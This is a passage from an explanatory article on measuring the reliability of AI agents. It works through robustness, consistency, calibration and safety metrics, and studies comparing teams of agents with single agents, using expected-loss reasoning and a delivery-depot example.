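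Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In late November 2026, the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still listed the same 15 agents. It had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model, so it cannot show whether the pattern has continued.

Part of the contrast between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability comes from the scales. Even a very weak agent has a high reliability score, which leaves less room for improvement. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on only 20.5% of τ-bench runs but has a reliability score of 0.70, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page, while GPT-5.5 had 79.5% and 0.89, according to its *Agent* page. Accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability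 by only 8, but GPT-5.5 removed 48% of its predecessor's failures and 42% of its shortfall from perfect reliability, which is nearly the same rate of progress. The difference in scales explains the GAIA results less well, since Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate there than its predecessor but no more reliable.

### Robustness and the minimax rule

Each robustness metric is a ratio of two accuracies:

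$$\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{accuracy under normal conditions}},\;1\right).$$

Robustness compares an agent's performance under normal and changed conditions, which are two task distributions in terms of expected loss. Most of the 15 models lost little accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others, which Rabanser and colleagues found counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems more serious than an unusual phrase. They note that their tests cover only some of the changes an agent meets in use.

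A ratio leaves out how good the agent was to begin with. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku has a robustness of 0.98 and GPT-5.2 only 0.92. Yet GPT-5.2 still succeeded on more than half of the tasks under changed conditions, and Haiku on about a fifth. For a user who knows what share $q$ of tasks will come under changed conditions, the relevant figure is

$$r=(1-q)\,r_{\text{normal}}+q\,r_{\text{changed}}.$$

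With a 0–1 loss, GPT-5.2 has the lower expected loss whatever $q$ is.

Suppose high demand at the depot occurs on 30% of nights instead of 10%. The table shows the expected losses of planners A (never send), B (always send) and C (follow the forecast), along with the robustness ratio for their correct decisions.

| Planner | Loss at 10% | Loss at 30% | Correct at 10% | Correct at 30% | Robustness |
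|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 2.85 | 7.55 | 89% | 87% | 0.98 |

Planner C looks almost perfectly robust because it makes the right decision nearly as often as before, but its expected loss is more than two and a half times as high. The forecast misses one high-demand night in five, and there are now three times as many such nights, so shortages have tripled too. If $h$ is the share of high-demand nights, planner C's expected loss is $0.5+23.5h$ a night. Planner B always loses 5, so it is the better choice when $h$ is above about 19%.

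Excess loss measures how much of this deterioration a better planner could have avoided. At 30%, even a quiet forecast leaves an 8.7% chance of high demand, which is above the 5% threshold where sending an extra delivery starts to reduce expected loss. The best policy is therefore to send one every night, which gives a Bayes risk of 5. Of the 4.70 rise in planner C's expected loss, 2.15 comes from the harder conditions and would affect any planner. The other 2.55 arises because C still sends no extra delivery after a quiet forecast. To avoid it, a planner would need information that demand had changed.

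If the depot does not know how common high demand will be, it can follow Wald's advice for decisions without a prior and use the *minimax rule*, which is to choose the policy with the lowest maximum expected loss over all the conditions considered possible. If the share of high-demand nights could be anything from 0 to 100%, the depot would choose planner B under this rule. No policy can have a lower maximum expected loss, because both actions lose at least 5 on a high-demand night.

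This protection raises expected loss by 2.15 a night if high demand stays at 10%. It may also be unnecessary. If the depot has records showing that the share never exceeds 15%, Planner C's expected loss is at most about 4, and the minimax rule selects C. The rule doesn't need a probability for each condition, but someone still has to decide which conditions to include.

The minimax rule also avoids the main weakness of the robustness ratio. A planner that sent six extra deliveries every night would lose 30 a night no matter how demand changed. It would be perfectly robust by that ratio, but no depot using the minimax rule would choose it over planner B.

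### Consistency over repeated runs

Suppose two agents each fail 10% of the time. The steady agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks and succeeds on the rest. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any task each time it tries. If every failure causes the same loss, and the total loss is the sum of these losses, the two agents have the same expected loss.

Outcome consistency separates them. With $T$ tasks, and $\hat p_t$ as the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, it is

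$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic one scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 given enough runs of each task. With only five runs, its score would average about 0.71, because by chance some tasks look more consistent than they are. Rabanser and colleagues corrected an early version of the metric that mistakenly gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree.

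Outcome consistency counts repeated failure as much as repeated success. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent succeeds on 12.9% of runs and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, level with agents that succeed on 68% to 79%. The depot's planners would all score 1 for consistency on a replay of the same evenings, since each would repeat its decisions, but their expected losses range from 2.85 to 10.

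The difference between the steady and erratic agents matters to a user whose losses do not simply add up across runs. If the user picks a task at random and runs it five times, the steady agent has a 90% chance of succeeding every time, and the erratic agent has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance. The steady agent therefore has the lower expected loss if a customer will pay only for five successes in a row. The erratic agent does better if each task is a delivery to a different shop and a shop cancels its contract after two failures in a row. Over two nights, the steady agent loses 10% of the shops and the erratic agent loses 1%. If each cancellation adds 1,000 to the loss, expected loss rises by 100 per shop for the steady agent and 10 for the erratic one.

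It also matters whether someone can respond to the failures. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed set of failures is easier to debug and to use safely, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. If a competent person did the tenth of tasks that the steady agent fails, nearly all of its failures would disappear. The erratic agent has no such group of tasks. However, if the user can recognise a failed attempt and it does no damage, telling the erratic agent to try again would cut its failure rate from 10% to 1%, while the steady agent would fail the same tasks again.

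Inconsistency is sometimes harmful in itself. In one of their examples, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five identical requests and refuses it on the other two. An airline that treats equal customers differently may face complaints or a lawsuit, even if each decision would have been defensible alone. To account for this harm, a loss function would have to score a group of requests together rather than each one separately.

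The same reasoning applies to resources. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that uses 1,000 tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, on one run and 50,000 on the next. If the user only has to pay for the tokens, the expected loss depends on the average number used. If one expensive run can exhaust a budget or miss a deadline, the variation raises the expected loss too. Taking the same actions in the same order helps people who audit the agent, but it is worth little to a user who only needs the result.

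### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of inconsistency in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They studied agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, on a benchmark called OSWorld. They define reliability as the probability that all of an agent's runs of the same task succeed. If the agent succeeds on $c_x$ of $n$ runs of task $x$, one can estimate the probability that $k$ runs all succeed by

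$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac1T\sum_x\frac{\binom{c_x}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The more common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Agent S3, running on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. So on roughly 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

As with failure-free operation, we can assign a loss of 1 if any of the $k$ runs fails, which makes the expected loss 1 − pass^k. This loss function suits a company that needs a procedure to work every time. For someone who can pick the best of ten drafts, it is more appropriate to assign a loss of 1 only if all $k$ runs fail. The expected loss is then 1 − pass@k, which is 0.22 for the same agent instead of 0.64.

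Language models choose their words partly at random, which could explain the variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues turned this randomness off for three smaller models and measured the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded. The share rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Even without the randomness, this share was lower for each model than its success rate in a single run. In another experiment, cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

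Unclear instructions had a larger effect. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the test would check, without explaining how to do the task. In separate experiments, they kept the original wording but let the agent retry up to five times. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed. In the other, a simulated user also explained what was wrong. The table gives the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

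| Model | Original task | Clearer task | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt at a clearer task worked slightly better than several attempts at an unclear one. Some of the original failures therefore came from reasonable readings of the request that the test did not accept. In those cases the agent lacked information about the loss function that skill could not replace. A clearer request can lower the Bayes risk, just as a better forecast can. The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the clarifications came from the tests themselves.

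They also tried to make the agents' plans more stable. After several runs of a task, a language model compared the successes and failures and wrote a plan for the next runs. Following the same plan every time helps only if the plan is good. Two rounds of this process raised GPT-5's share on the clearer tasks from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%.

### When stated confidence changes the loss

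An agent's stated confidence affects its expected loss only if someone acts on that confidence. If the depot carries out every plan from planner C, C's expected loss is 2.85 a night whether it reports 60% or 99% confidence.

To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort runs into groups by stated confidence. For group $b$, with $n_b$ of the $N$ runs, they compare the average confidence $\bar c_b$ with the share of successes $\bar y_b$:

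$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar y_b-\bar c_b|.$$

A calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. An agent can be calibrated without giving any useful warning if it reports its average success rate for every task. Such an agent lacks discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures.

Suppose three agents each attempt 1,000 tasks and fail 100, all in a group of 200 difficult tasks. A person has time to review the 200 results with the lowest confidence and corrects every failure among them.

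| Stated confidence | Calibration | Brier score | Failures left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 1 | 0.91 | About 80 |
| 50% on the difficult tasks, 100% on the others | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 30% on the difficult tasks, 60% on the others | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0 |

All three agents would have the same expected loss without a reviewer. With one, the reviewer has to choose at random which results to check from the agent that always says 90%, and misses most of the failures. The agent that says 30% or 60% badly underestimates its chance of success, but the reviewer still checks the right tasks. This agent still has the worst Brier score, the only metric that counts towards predictability in the overall reliability score. Calibration would matter more if the reviewer checked every result below a fixed confidence, such as 70%, because the reviewer would then have to check all 1,000 of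 this agent's results.

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not clearly on GAIA. The improvement on τ-bench was still of little practical use, because for most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The agents rated their own work after finishing, and other ways of estimating confidence might do better. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because most users of commercial models cannot access the models' internal signals.

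Even ideal confidence scores give only the probability that a decision is correct. Planner C's decision is correct on 47% of nights after an alarm and on 97.6% of nights after a quiet forecast. A dispatcher who checked only the alarm nights, when confidence is low, could cancel 90 unneeded deliveries in every 1,000 nights and avoid a loss of 450. But all 20 shortages, with a total loss of 2,000, happen after quiet forecasts, when confidence is high. To decide which plans to check, the dispatcher would also need to know how bad each possible mistake is.

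### A safety score that is an expected loss

The safety score is the part of the profile closest to expected loss. A language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Let $w$ be the severity of the worst violation in a run, on a scale that the researchers set, with $w=0$ if there is none. The score is

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[w\mid\text{violation}]=1-\mathbb{E}[w].$$

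The two sides are equal because runs without a violation add nothing to the average severity across all runs. So 1 minus the safety score is an expected loss, with $w$ as the loss function and the benchmark's tasks as the task distribution. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5.1% of runs, and those violations had an average severity of 0.625, so its expected severity per run was 0.03. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs, with an average severity of 0.70 per violating run, so its expected severity was 0.45.

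Rabanser and colleagues attribute this product of probability and severity to Kaplan and Garrick, who argued against reducing risk to it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a safety score of about 0.99, and averaging this with the other scores would make a dangerous agent look more reliable. They prefer to treat any decline in safety as violating a separate, hard constraint.

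Keeping the safety score separate solves only part of the problem because the score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, on 4% of tasks would also score 0.99. The two metrics used to calculate the score do distinguish these agents. The catastrophic agent has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, while the other has a compliance of 0.96 and a harm score of 0.75.

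### A profile or a single number?

A profile shows developers what to work on. If an agent's accuracy falls when users reword their requests, its developer can train it on more varied wording. A single expected loss would not reveal the cause. A profile also requires fewer assumptions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical engineering definition of reliability does not yet transfer to AI agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, which tasks agents will meet, or under what conditions they will work. They present their metrics as a working measure until researchers settle these questions. The same open questions make it hard to calculate an expected loss for a general-purpose agent.

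But a buyer usually has to choose one agent, and a profile may not be enough to decide which. Averaging the scores produces a ranking that few users would want. On the dashboard, an agent that succeeds on 27.6% of runs has an overall reliability of 0.76, ahead of one that succeeds on 52.8% and scores 0.73. The second agent fails far less often, which matters more to someone who simply needs tasks done. Rabanser and colleagues do not recommend relying on the average alone. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call for profiles "alongside accuracy, not instead of it".

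They also let users change the weights, partly to answer the objection that more of each property is not always better. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm, for example, wants different ideas each time and can leave consistency out. But changing the weights would not turn the average into an expected loss. An agent's success rate when users reword their requests is its robustness multiplied by its accuracy, not a weighted sum of the two.

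The success rates behind the scores are more useful for this purpose. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents over repeated runs at different levels of task change and tool failure. The approach comes partly from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults to see how a system copes. To calculate the expected loss for a particular use, a user could weight the success rate at each level by how often that level occurs in practice, then factor in the losses from failures.

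A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable agents will make these extra measures redundant. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect agents to keep falling short as researchers design harder benchmarks. As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

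How close to perfect is close enough depends on the worst possible failure. If successes cost nothing and no failure costs more than $M$, then

$$r\le(1-\text{accuracy})\,M.$$

If an agent's accuracy is 99% and its worst failure has a loss of 10,000, its expected loss could be anywhere from almost 0 to 100, depending on which failures occur. At 99.999% accuracy, it cannot exceed 0.1. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the nature of their failures stops mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, but admit they could be wrong. Extending the trend in their data as a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years, although they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

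This bound also requires that the accuracy be the agent's accuracy in actual use and that its successes be harmless. An agent that scores 99.9% on a benchmark may do worse when customers word their requests differently, and only a robustness test would reveal that in advance. An agent with a high score may also cause damage while completing its tasks, as the harmful successes in VERIHARM-BENCH showed.

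## Can splitting a plan among several AI agents reduce its expected loss?

Many planning systems divide their work among several agents. At the depot, one agent might read the forecast, a second draft the schedule and a third check it. Ao and colleagues studied whether this makes the final decision more reliable. Their paper has two versions with the same title but mostly different content. The March 2026 version proves that agents that only pass on conclusions from shared evidence cannot reach a lower expected loss than one ideal decision maker who sees all of it. The November 2026 version works out what agents should report when their messages are short and a coordinator can return to the original records.

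Language models fall short of an ideal decision maker because they overlook details in long documents and make calculation errors, so a team of models can still do better than a single one. Splitting a plan may lose information between the agents, but it may also make each agent's job easier.

### A team against one ideal planner

In the first version's model, the agents form a network. Each agent may see a common signal, such as the user's request, and a private one, such as the result from a software tool. Each agent applies its decision rule to these signals and any messages it has received, then sends a message of limited length. The last agent chooses the action, which the loss function scores. The network's reliability is the lowest expected loss it can reach. Ao and colleagues compare this loss with the Bayes risk of a single decision maker who has the same information, knows every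 relevant probability, and can read and calculate without limit.

Suppose that nobody in the network has any evidence beyond $o$, which the single decision maker also sees. The proof has four steps.

1. The first agent's message depends only on $o$ and perhaps on some randomness of its own. The single decision maker can apply the same rule to $o$, toss the same kind of coin, and produce each possible message with the same probability.
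2. It can then do the same for the second agent, whose rule uses $o$ and the first message, and so on until the last agent's rule gives an action.
3. In every state, the decision maker now takes each action with the same probability as the team. Its expected loss is therefore the same.
4. Imitating the team is only one of the policies open to it. The Bayes rule has the lowest expected loss of all policies that use $o$, including random ones, so it does at least as well as the team.

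Agents cannot reduce the expected loss below 2.85 a night by discussing the depot's forecast, however many take part. Tran and Kiela (2026) make the same argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* about the probability of a wrong answer, which is the expected 0–1 loss.

A team can still do better than each of its members if they hold different evidence. *Raven* (EverMind AI, 2026) gives an example with two fair coins. One agent can see only the first coin, another can see only the second, and the task is to say whether they match. Either agent alone is right half the time. If both report what they see to a third agent, that agent is always right. The theorem allows this because the ideal decision maker would see both coins. A single agent that could see both would do as well as the team.

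### What a handover loses

Now suppose that the last agent receives only a message $m$ in place of the full evidence $o$. Let $p_o(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ given the evidence and $q_m(s)$ its probability given the message. The size of the loss is easiest to derive when the agent's task is to state these probabilities. Under *logarithmic loss*, the agent loses $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the true state. The best it can do is state what it believes, so the message raises its expected loss by

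$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q_m(s)]-\mathbb{E}[-\log p_o(s)]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s p_o(s)\log\frac{p_o(s)}{q_m(s)}\right].$$

We get the right-hand side by averaging over the state with the evidence and the message held fixed. Once we know the evidence, the message adds no information about the state, so the correct weights are $p_o(s)$. The sum in the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two beliefs are and is never negative. Its average is the *conditional mutual information* $I(S;O\mid M)$, which is how much information about the state the full evidence would still add for someone who already has the message.

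The Brier score gives a simpler result. Let $p$ be the probability of high demand given all the evidence, let $q$ be the probability stated after the handover, and let $x$ be 1 if demand turns out high and 0 otherwise. The loss from stating $q$ is $(q-x)^2$, and its expected value given the evidence is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. Someone with all the evidence would state $p$ and still have an expected loss of $p(1-p)$, so the handover adds $\mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2]$ to the expected loss.

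Ao and colleagues also prove in the first version that these losses add up along a chain of agents. Each handover increases the total loss by the amount of information about the state that it drops, and no later agent can restore that information without going back to the evidence.

If the forecast is lost in a handover at the depot, the planner's belief is 10% every night, when it should be 47% after an alarm and 2.4% otherwise. This adds about 0.11 to the expected logarithmic loss and 0.028 to the expected Brier score. Under the depot's loss function, the lowest attainable expected loss rises from 2.85 to 5, which is the Bayes risk without a forecast.

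A short message can contain everything a planner needs from the evidence, whatever the planner's loss function, if it gives the correct probability of each state. At the depot, a message that gives the chance of high demand as 47% or 2.4% is as useful to the planner as the forecast itself.

### Rereading the evidence or adding to it

Many teams include an agent that reviews the plan. At the depot, planner B sends an extra delivery every night. A reviewer that rereads the forecast can correct this and cut planner B's expected loss from 5 to 2.85. Rereading can remove excess loss but cannot lower the Bayes risk, so the same reviewer cannot improve planner C, which already makes the best use of the forecast.

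A second forecast can reduce the expected loss. Suppose it is as good as the first, and that their errors are independent on nights with the same demand. In 1,000 nights, we would expect the following results.

| Alarms | Nights | Of these, high demand | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 733 | 4 | No extra delivery |
| One | 194 | 32 | Extra delivery |
| Two | 73 | 64 | Extra delivery |

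The depot sends 267 extra deliveries, for a loss of 1,335, and has 4 shortages, for a loss of 400. The Bayes risk falls to about 1.74 a night. Much of this gain depends on the two forecasts being independent. If the second forecast repeated the first on a random half of nights, and the planner couldn't tell which, the Bayes risk would be 2.29. If it always repeated the first, the Bayes risk would stay at 2.85.

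The second version of the paper compares two reviewers of an agent's plans. In eight test cases, a language agent proposed a complete service assignment from short reports about which providers were available. One reviewer saw only the proposal and the same reports, while the other could also request the full records.

| Procedure | Correct decisions | Extra records read per case |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 5 of 8 | 0 |
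| Review of the reports | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Review with access to records | 8 of 8 | 2.25 |

There were only eight cases, but Ao and colleagues could also calculate the best decision that the reports allowed. The planner and the first reviewer had already made that decision every time. Those decisions still had a 45% chance of being wrong on average because the reports left out information the plan needed, so thinking further about the reports could not have helped.

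### What to put in a short report

If messages must be short, someone has to decide which facts to keep. Suppose one agent sees both of the depot's forecasts and passes a message to the planner. For each possible message, the table gives the amount of information about demand, measured as the reduction in expected logarithmic loss, and the lowest expected loss the depot could reach using that message.

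| What the planner learns | Information | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The number of alarms | 0.186 | 1.74 |
| Whether both forecasts raised an alarm | 0.146 | 3.97 |
| Whether at least one did | 0.126 | 1.74 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |

The second message contains more information than the third and has a better Brier score, yet it more than doubles the depot's loss. When the planner is told that the forecasts did not both raise an alarm, the chance of high demand is 3.9%, just below the 5% at which a delivery becomes worthwhile, so it sends nothing. The depot then runs short on the 32 nights in every 1,000 that have high demand and exactly one alarm. The third message does not increase the loss because it separates the nights when the planner should send a delivery from the nights when it should not.

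The second version of the paper studies this choice for plans that must combine facts from several sources. Suppose a delivery needs a driver and a loading bay at the same time, and each is free in only one of 100 time slots, numbered 00 to 99. One agent knows the driver's slot, another knows the bay's, and each may report one digit. If both report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks to find out whether the driver and the bay are free at the same time. If one agent reports the first digit and the other reports the second, each still sends the same amount of information, but only one slot fits both reports, and two checks are always enough.

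Ao and colleagues then consider a coordinator that must always reach a correct plan, or correctly conclude that none exists, and can accept a penalty to read an agent's full record. They assume that the sources are independent and that spare resources can go unused. Under these conditions, two kinds of report are enough. A *location report* names the most likely resources and groups everything else together, including the case where nothing is available. A *status report* uses one message for the case where nothing is available and any remaining messages to name resources.

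Suppose the depot has four deliveries and three vans, so an outside driver must take one of the deliveries. For each delivery, a separate agent checks six outside drivers. There is a 40% chance that none is free. Otherwise exactly one is free, and each driver is equally likely to be that one. The agent can send the coordinator only a yes or a no. A location report says whether the first driver on the agent's list is free, and a status report says whether any of the six is free. The coordinator needs a driver's name to make a booking.

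| Location reports | Status reports | Expected number of records read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.97 |

A location report sometimes gives a name immediately. If no location report does, a status report shows where to look. The best design therefore tells some agents to report location and others to report status, even though their situations are identical. With these probabilities, two status reports are best regardless of the number of deliveries, as long as only one delivery needs an outside driver.

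Choosing reports that most often let the coordinator answer without further reading can increase the number of records it has to read overall. In one family of problems in the second version, a case with 100 tasks needs one outside resource, and each task has a 10% chance of having one, under any of 100 equally likely names. Location reports allow an immediate answer most often, about 9.5% of the time, but the coordinator has to read an average of 9.1 records to complete every case correctly. Status reports almost never allow an immediate answer, but the coordinator needs to read at most one record. In larger problems of this family, the ratio between the numbers of records read with the two kinds of report grows without limit.

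Ao and colleagues checked the theory by trying all 207,632 possible report designs on 88 small problems, and the predicted minimum was correct every time. They also had language agents carry out 24 assignments. The agents made every decision correctly, and the coordinator read an average of 1.00 records with the mixed design, 1.46 with location reports alone and 1.58 with status reports alone. In 12 further assignments with unequal tasks and reading costs, a simpler design happened to have a slightly lower cost than the theoretically best one (5.83 against 6.08), although its true expected cost is higher (4.03 against 3.90).

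### How errors build up over a plan

A longer plan has more chances to fail. If a plan has 20 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Independence is a stronger assumption than this needs. For any plan,

$$P(\text{all succeed})=\prod_{j=1}^{20}P(\text{step }j\text{ succeeds}\mid\text{all earlier steps succeeded}).$$

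If each of these conditional probabilities is at least 99%, the plan succeeds at least 82% of the time, no matter how the failures are related. *Raven* gives a slightly looser bound of 80%, which is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, but this bound also holds when we know only that each step fails in at most 1% of all runs. If each step failed in exactly 1% of runs, the plan would succeed 80% of the time when no two steps failed in the same run, and 99% of the time when all the steps failed in the same runs.

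A 99% score on separate tests of each step doesn't guarantee either figure, because in a real plan a step starts from the state left by earlier steps, which may be harder to work with than the test inputs.

EverMind AI's bound also counts each handover as an operation that can fail. Suppose each step and each handover fails 1% of the time. Splitting a 20-step plan equally among four agents adds three handovers, which lowers the guaranteed minimum chance of success from 80% to 77%. With 20 agents doing one step each, there are 19 handovers and the minimum falls to 61%.

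An early mistake can also cause later ones. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had a small language model keep a running balance through long lists of transactions, with a new agent taking over every five transactions. Some transactions were fees, charged as a percentage of the balance. The agents got 7% of the fees wrong in the first ten transactions and 72% after the fiftieth, although each agent had about the same amount of text to read. When the balance before a late fee was already wrong, they got the fee wrong in 283 of 340 cases. When the balance was right, they made about as few mistakes late in the list (3 of 55) as early (5 of 91), so their arithmetic had not deteriorated.

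A check after each step can stop a mistake from spreading. Anchan and Sen model a checker that catches a share $q$ of failures, never spoils a correct result, and allows one retry. If a step fails with probability $e$ and a retry with probability $e_r$, the failure rate after the check is

$$e(1-q)+e\,q\,e_r.$$

With $e=e_r=1\%$ and $q=90\%$, a 20-step plan succeeds about 98% of the time. But a checker built on the same model may share its weaknesses. If that makes half of the failures undetectable to the checker, $q$ drops to 45% and the plan succeeds only about 89% of the time.

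All these figures use a 0–1 loss. With a graded loss, it also matters when a plan fails. At the depot, a failure at the second step may waste a few minutes, but by the nineteenth step vans may already have gone to the wrong shops.

### When a real team beats a real agent

Suppose a team and a single agent start from the same evidence. Let $r^*_O$ be the Bayes risk with all of it, and $r^*_M$ the Bayes risk with only what reaches the team's last agent. The difference between their actual expected losses is

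$$r_{\text{team}}-r_{\text{single}}=(r^*_M-r^*_O)+(\text{excess}_{\text{team}}-\text{excess}_{\text{single}}).$$

The theorem guarantees that the first bracket is never negative, but it puts no limit on the second. For example, if a depot's only planner overlooks the forecast in a long file and behaves like planner B, the depot loses 5 a night, while a team in which one agent finds the forecast and tells another about it can lose 2.85.

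Anchan and Sen model this trade-off for long tasks. A single agent has to carry a growing record, and its failure rate rises with the length of that record. A new agent starts with a short note and a low failure rate, but the note may leave something out. They add up the steps' failures on a logarithmic scale, on which small values are close to ordinary failure rates. Let each step add $k$ tokens to the record, let each token raise the failure rate by $\lambda$, and let a handover cost $h$ and leave a note of $s$ tokens. Using a new agent for each step is then better once the number of steps $L$ satisfies

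$$L>\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

In their illustration, each step raises the next one's failure rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and each handover adds about 2 points. A single agent does better on plans of up to 21 steps, and using a new agent for each step does better from 22 on. This is because the single agent's extra failures grow with the square of the plan's length, while failures from handovers grow only in proportion to it. Handing over every four or five steps would do better still. If the length of the record had no effect on accuracy, one agent would always do at least as well, which agrees with Ao and colleagues.

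The model was tested on 100 lists of transactions of each length. The table gives the share of lists for which its final balance was correct.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with a short record to 71% with the longest. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the agent after 12 transactions and had it do the next five using either the full history or a short note. Leaving out the fees, it failed on 5.2% of steps with the history and 2.0% with a note of about 180 tokens. An ideal decision maker could never do better with the note than with the full history. The experiment covered one small model, gpt-oss-20b, with little reasoning, and the team of agents wrote about twice as much text as the single agent on the shortest lists. Anchan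 and Sen predicted that teams would start to outperform the single agent at about 10 transactions, but they tested no lists short enough to show the single agent ahead.

Tran and Kiela found the opposite on shorter problems. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, and gave each system the same total number of tokens for reasoning. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly with 1,000 tokens, while the teams answered between 33.3% and 38.8% correctly. With 10,000 tokens, the best team scored 42.3% and the single agent 42.6%. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for any system to do much reasoning. Many of the gains reported for teams may therefore come from the extra computation that teams use.

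But when the researchers replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, the single agent lost its lead to a team that worked through the question in stages. Even with clean input, the two systems failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 9 of those 72 cases, the single agent wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave a different one.

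Whether a team does better than a single agent also depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations with matched computation. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 0.568 and every kind of team scored lower, from 0.170 to 0.346. Each crafting step depends on the one before, and the teams used much of their computation on messages about facts that every agent could already see.

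Across the six benchmarks, adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, and newer models exceed 45% on many more tasks. Independent agents reportedly amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

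*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams of small models could outperform much larger single models on tasks that make heavy use of tools. Most of the gain came from letting the coordinator reason, while reasoning by the other agents helped little or made performance worse.

The design of the split can matter more than the number of agents. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that includes a task in which investors' transactions are hidden in long tables of prices. When an expert gave each investor's records to separate agents, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, and the run cost about 16% more. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points at two to five times the cost. The expert's design made almost no difference for the older GPT-4o, whose score went from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen argue that shorter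 inputs cannot help a model that already fails on short ones.

Several agents can also attempt the same step and vote on the answer. Voting removes random slips but not mistakes that the agents share. In a simple model by Anchan and Sen, all the agents give the same answer with probability $\rho$ and otherwise answer independently. If each agent is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, then even a very large vote is wrong with probability $\rho\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon$ = 5.5% and $\rho$ = 0.12, this is about 0.7%.

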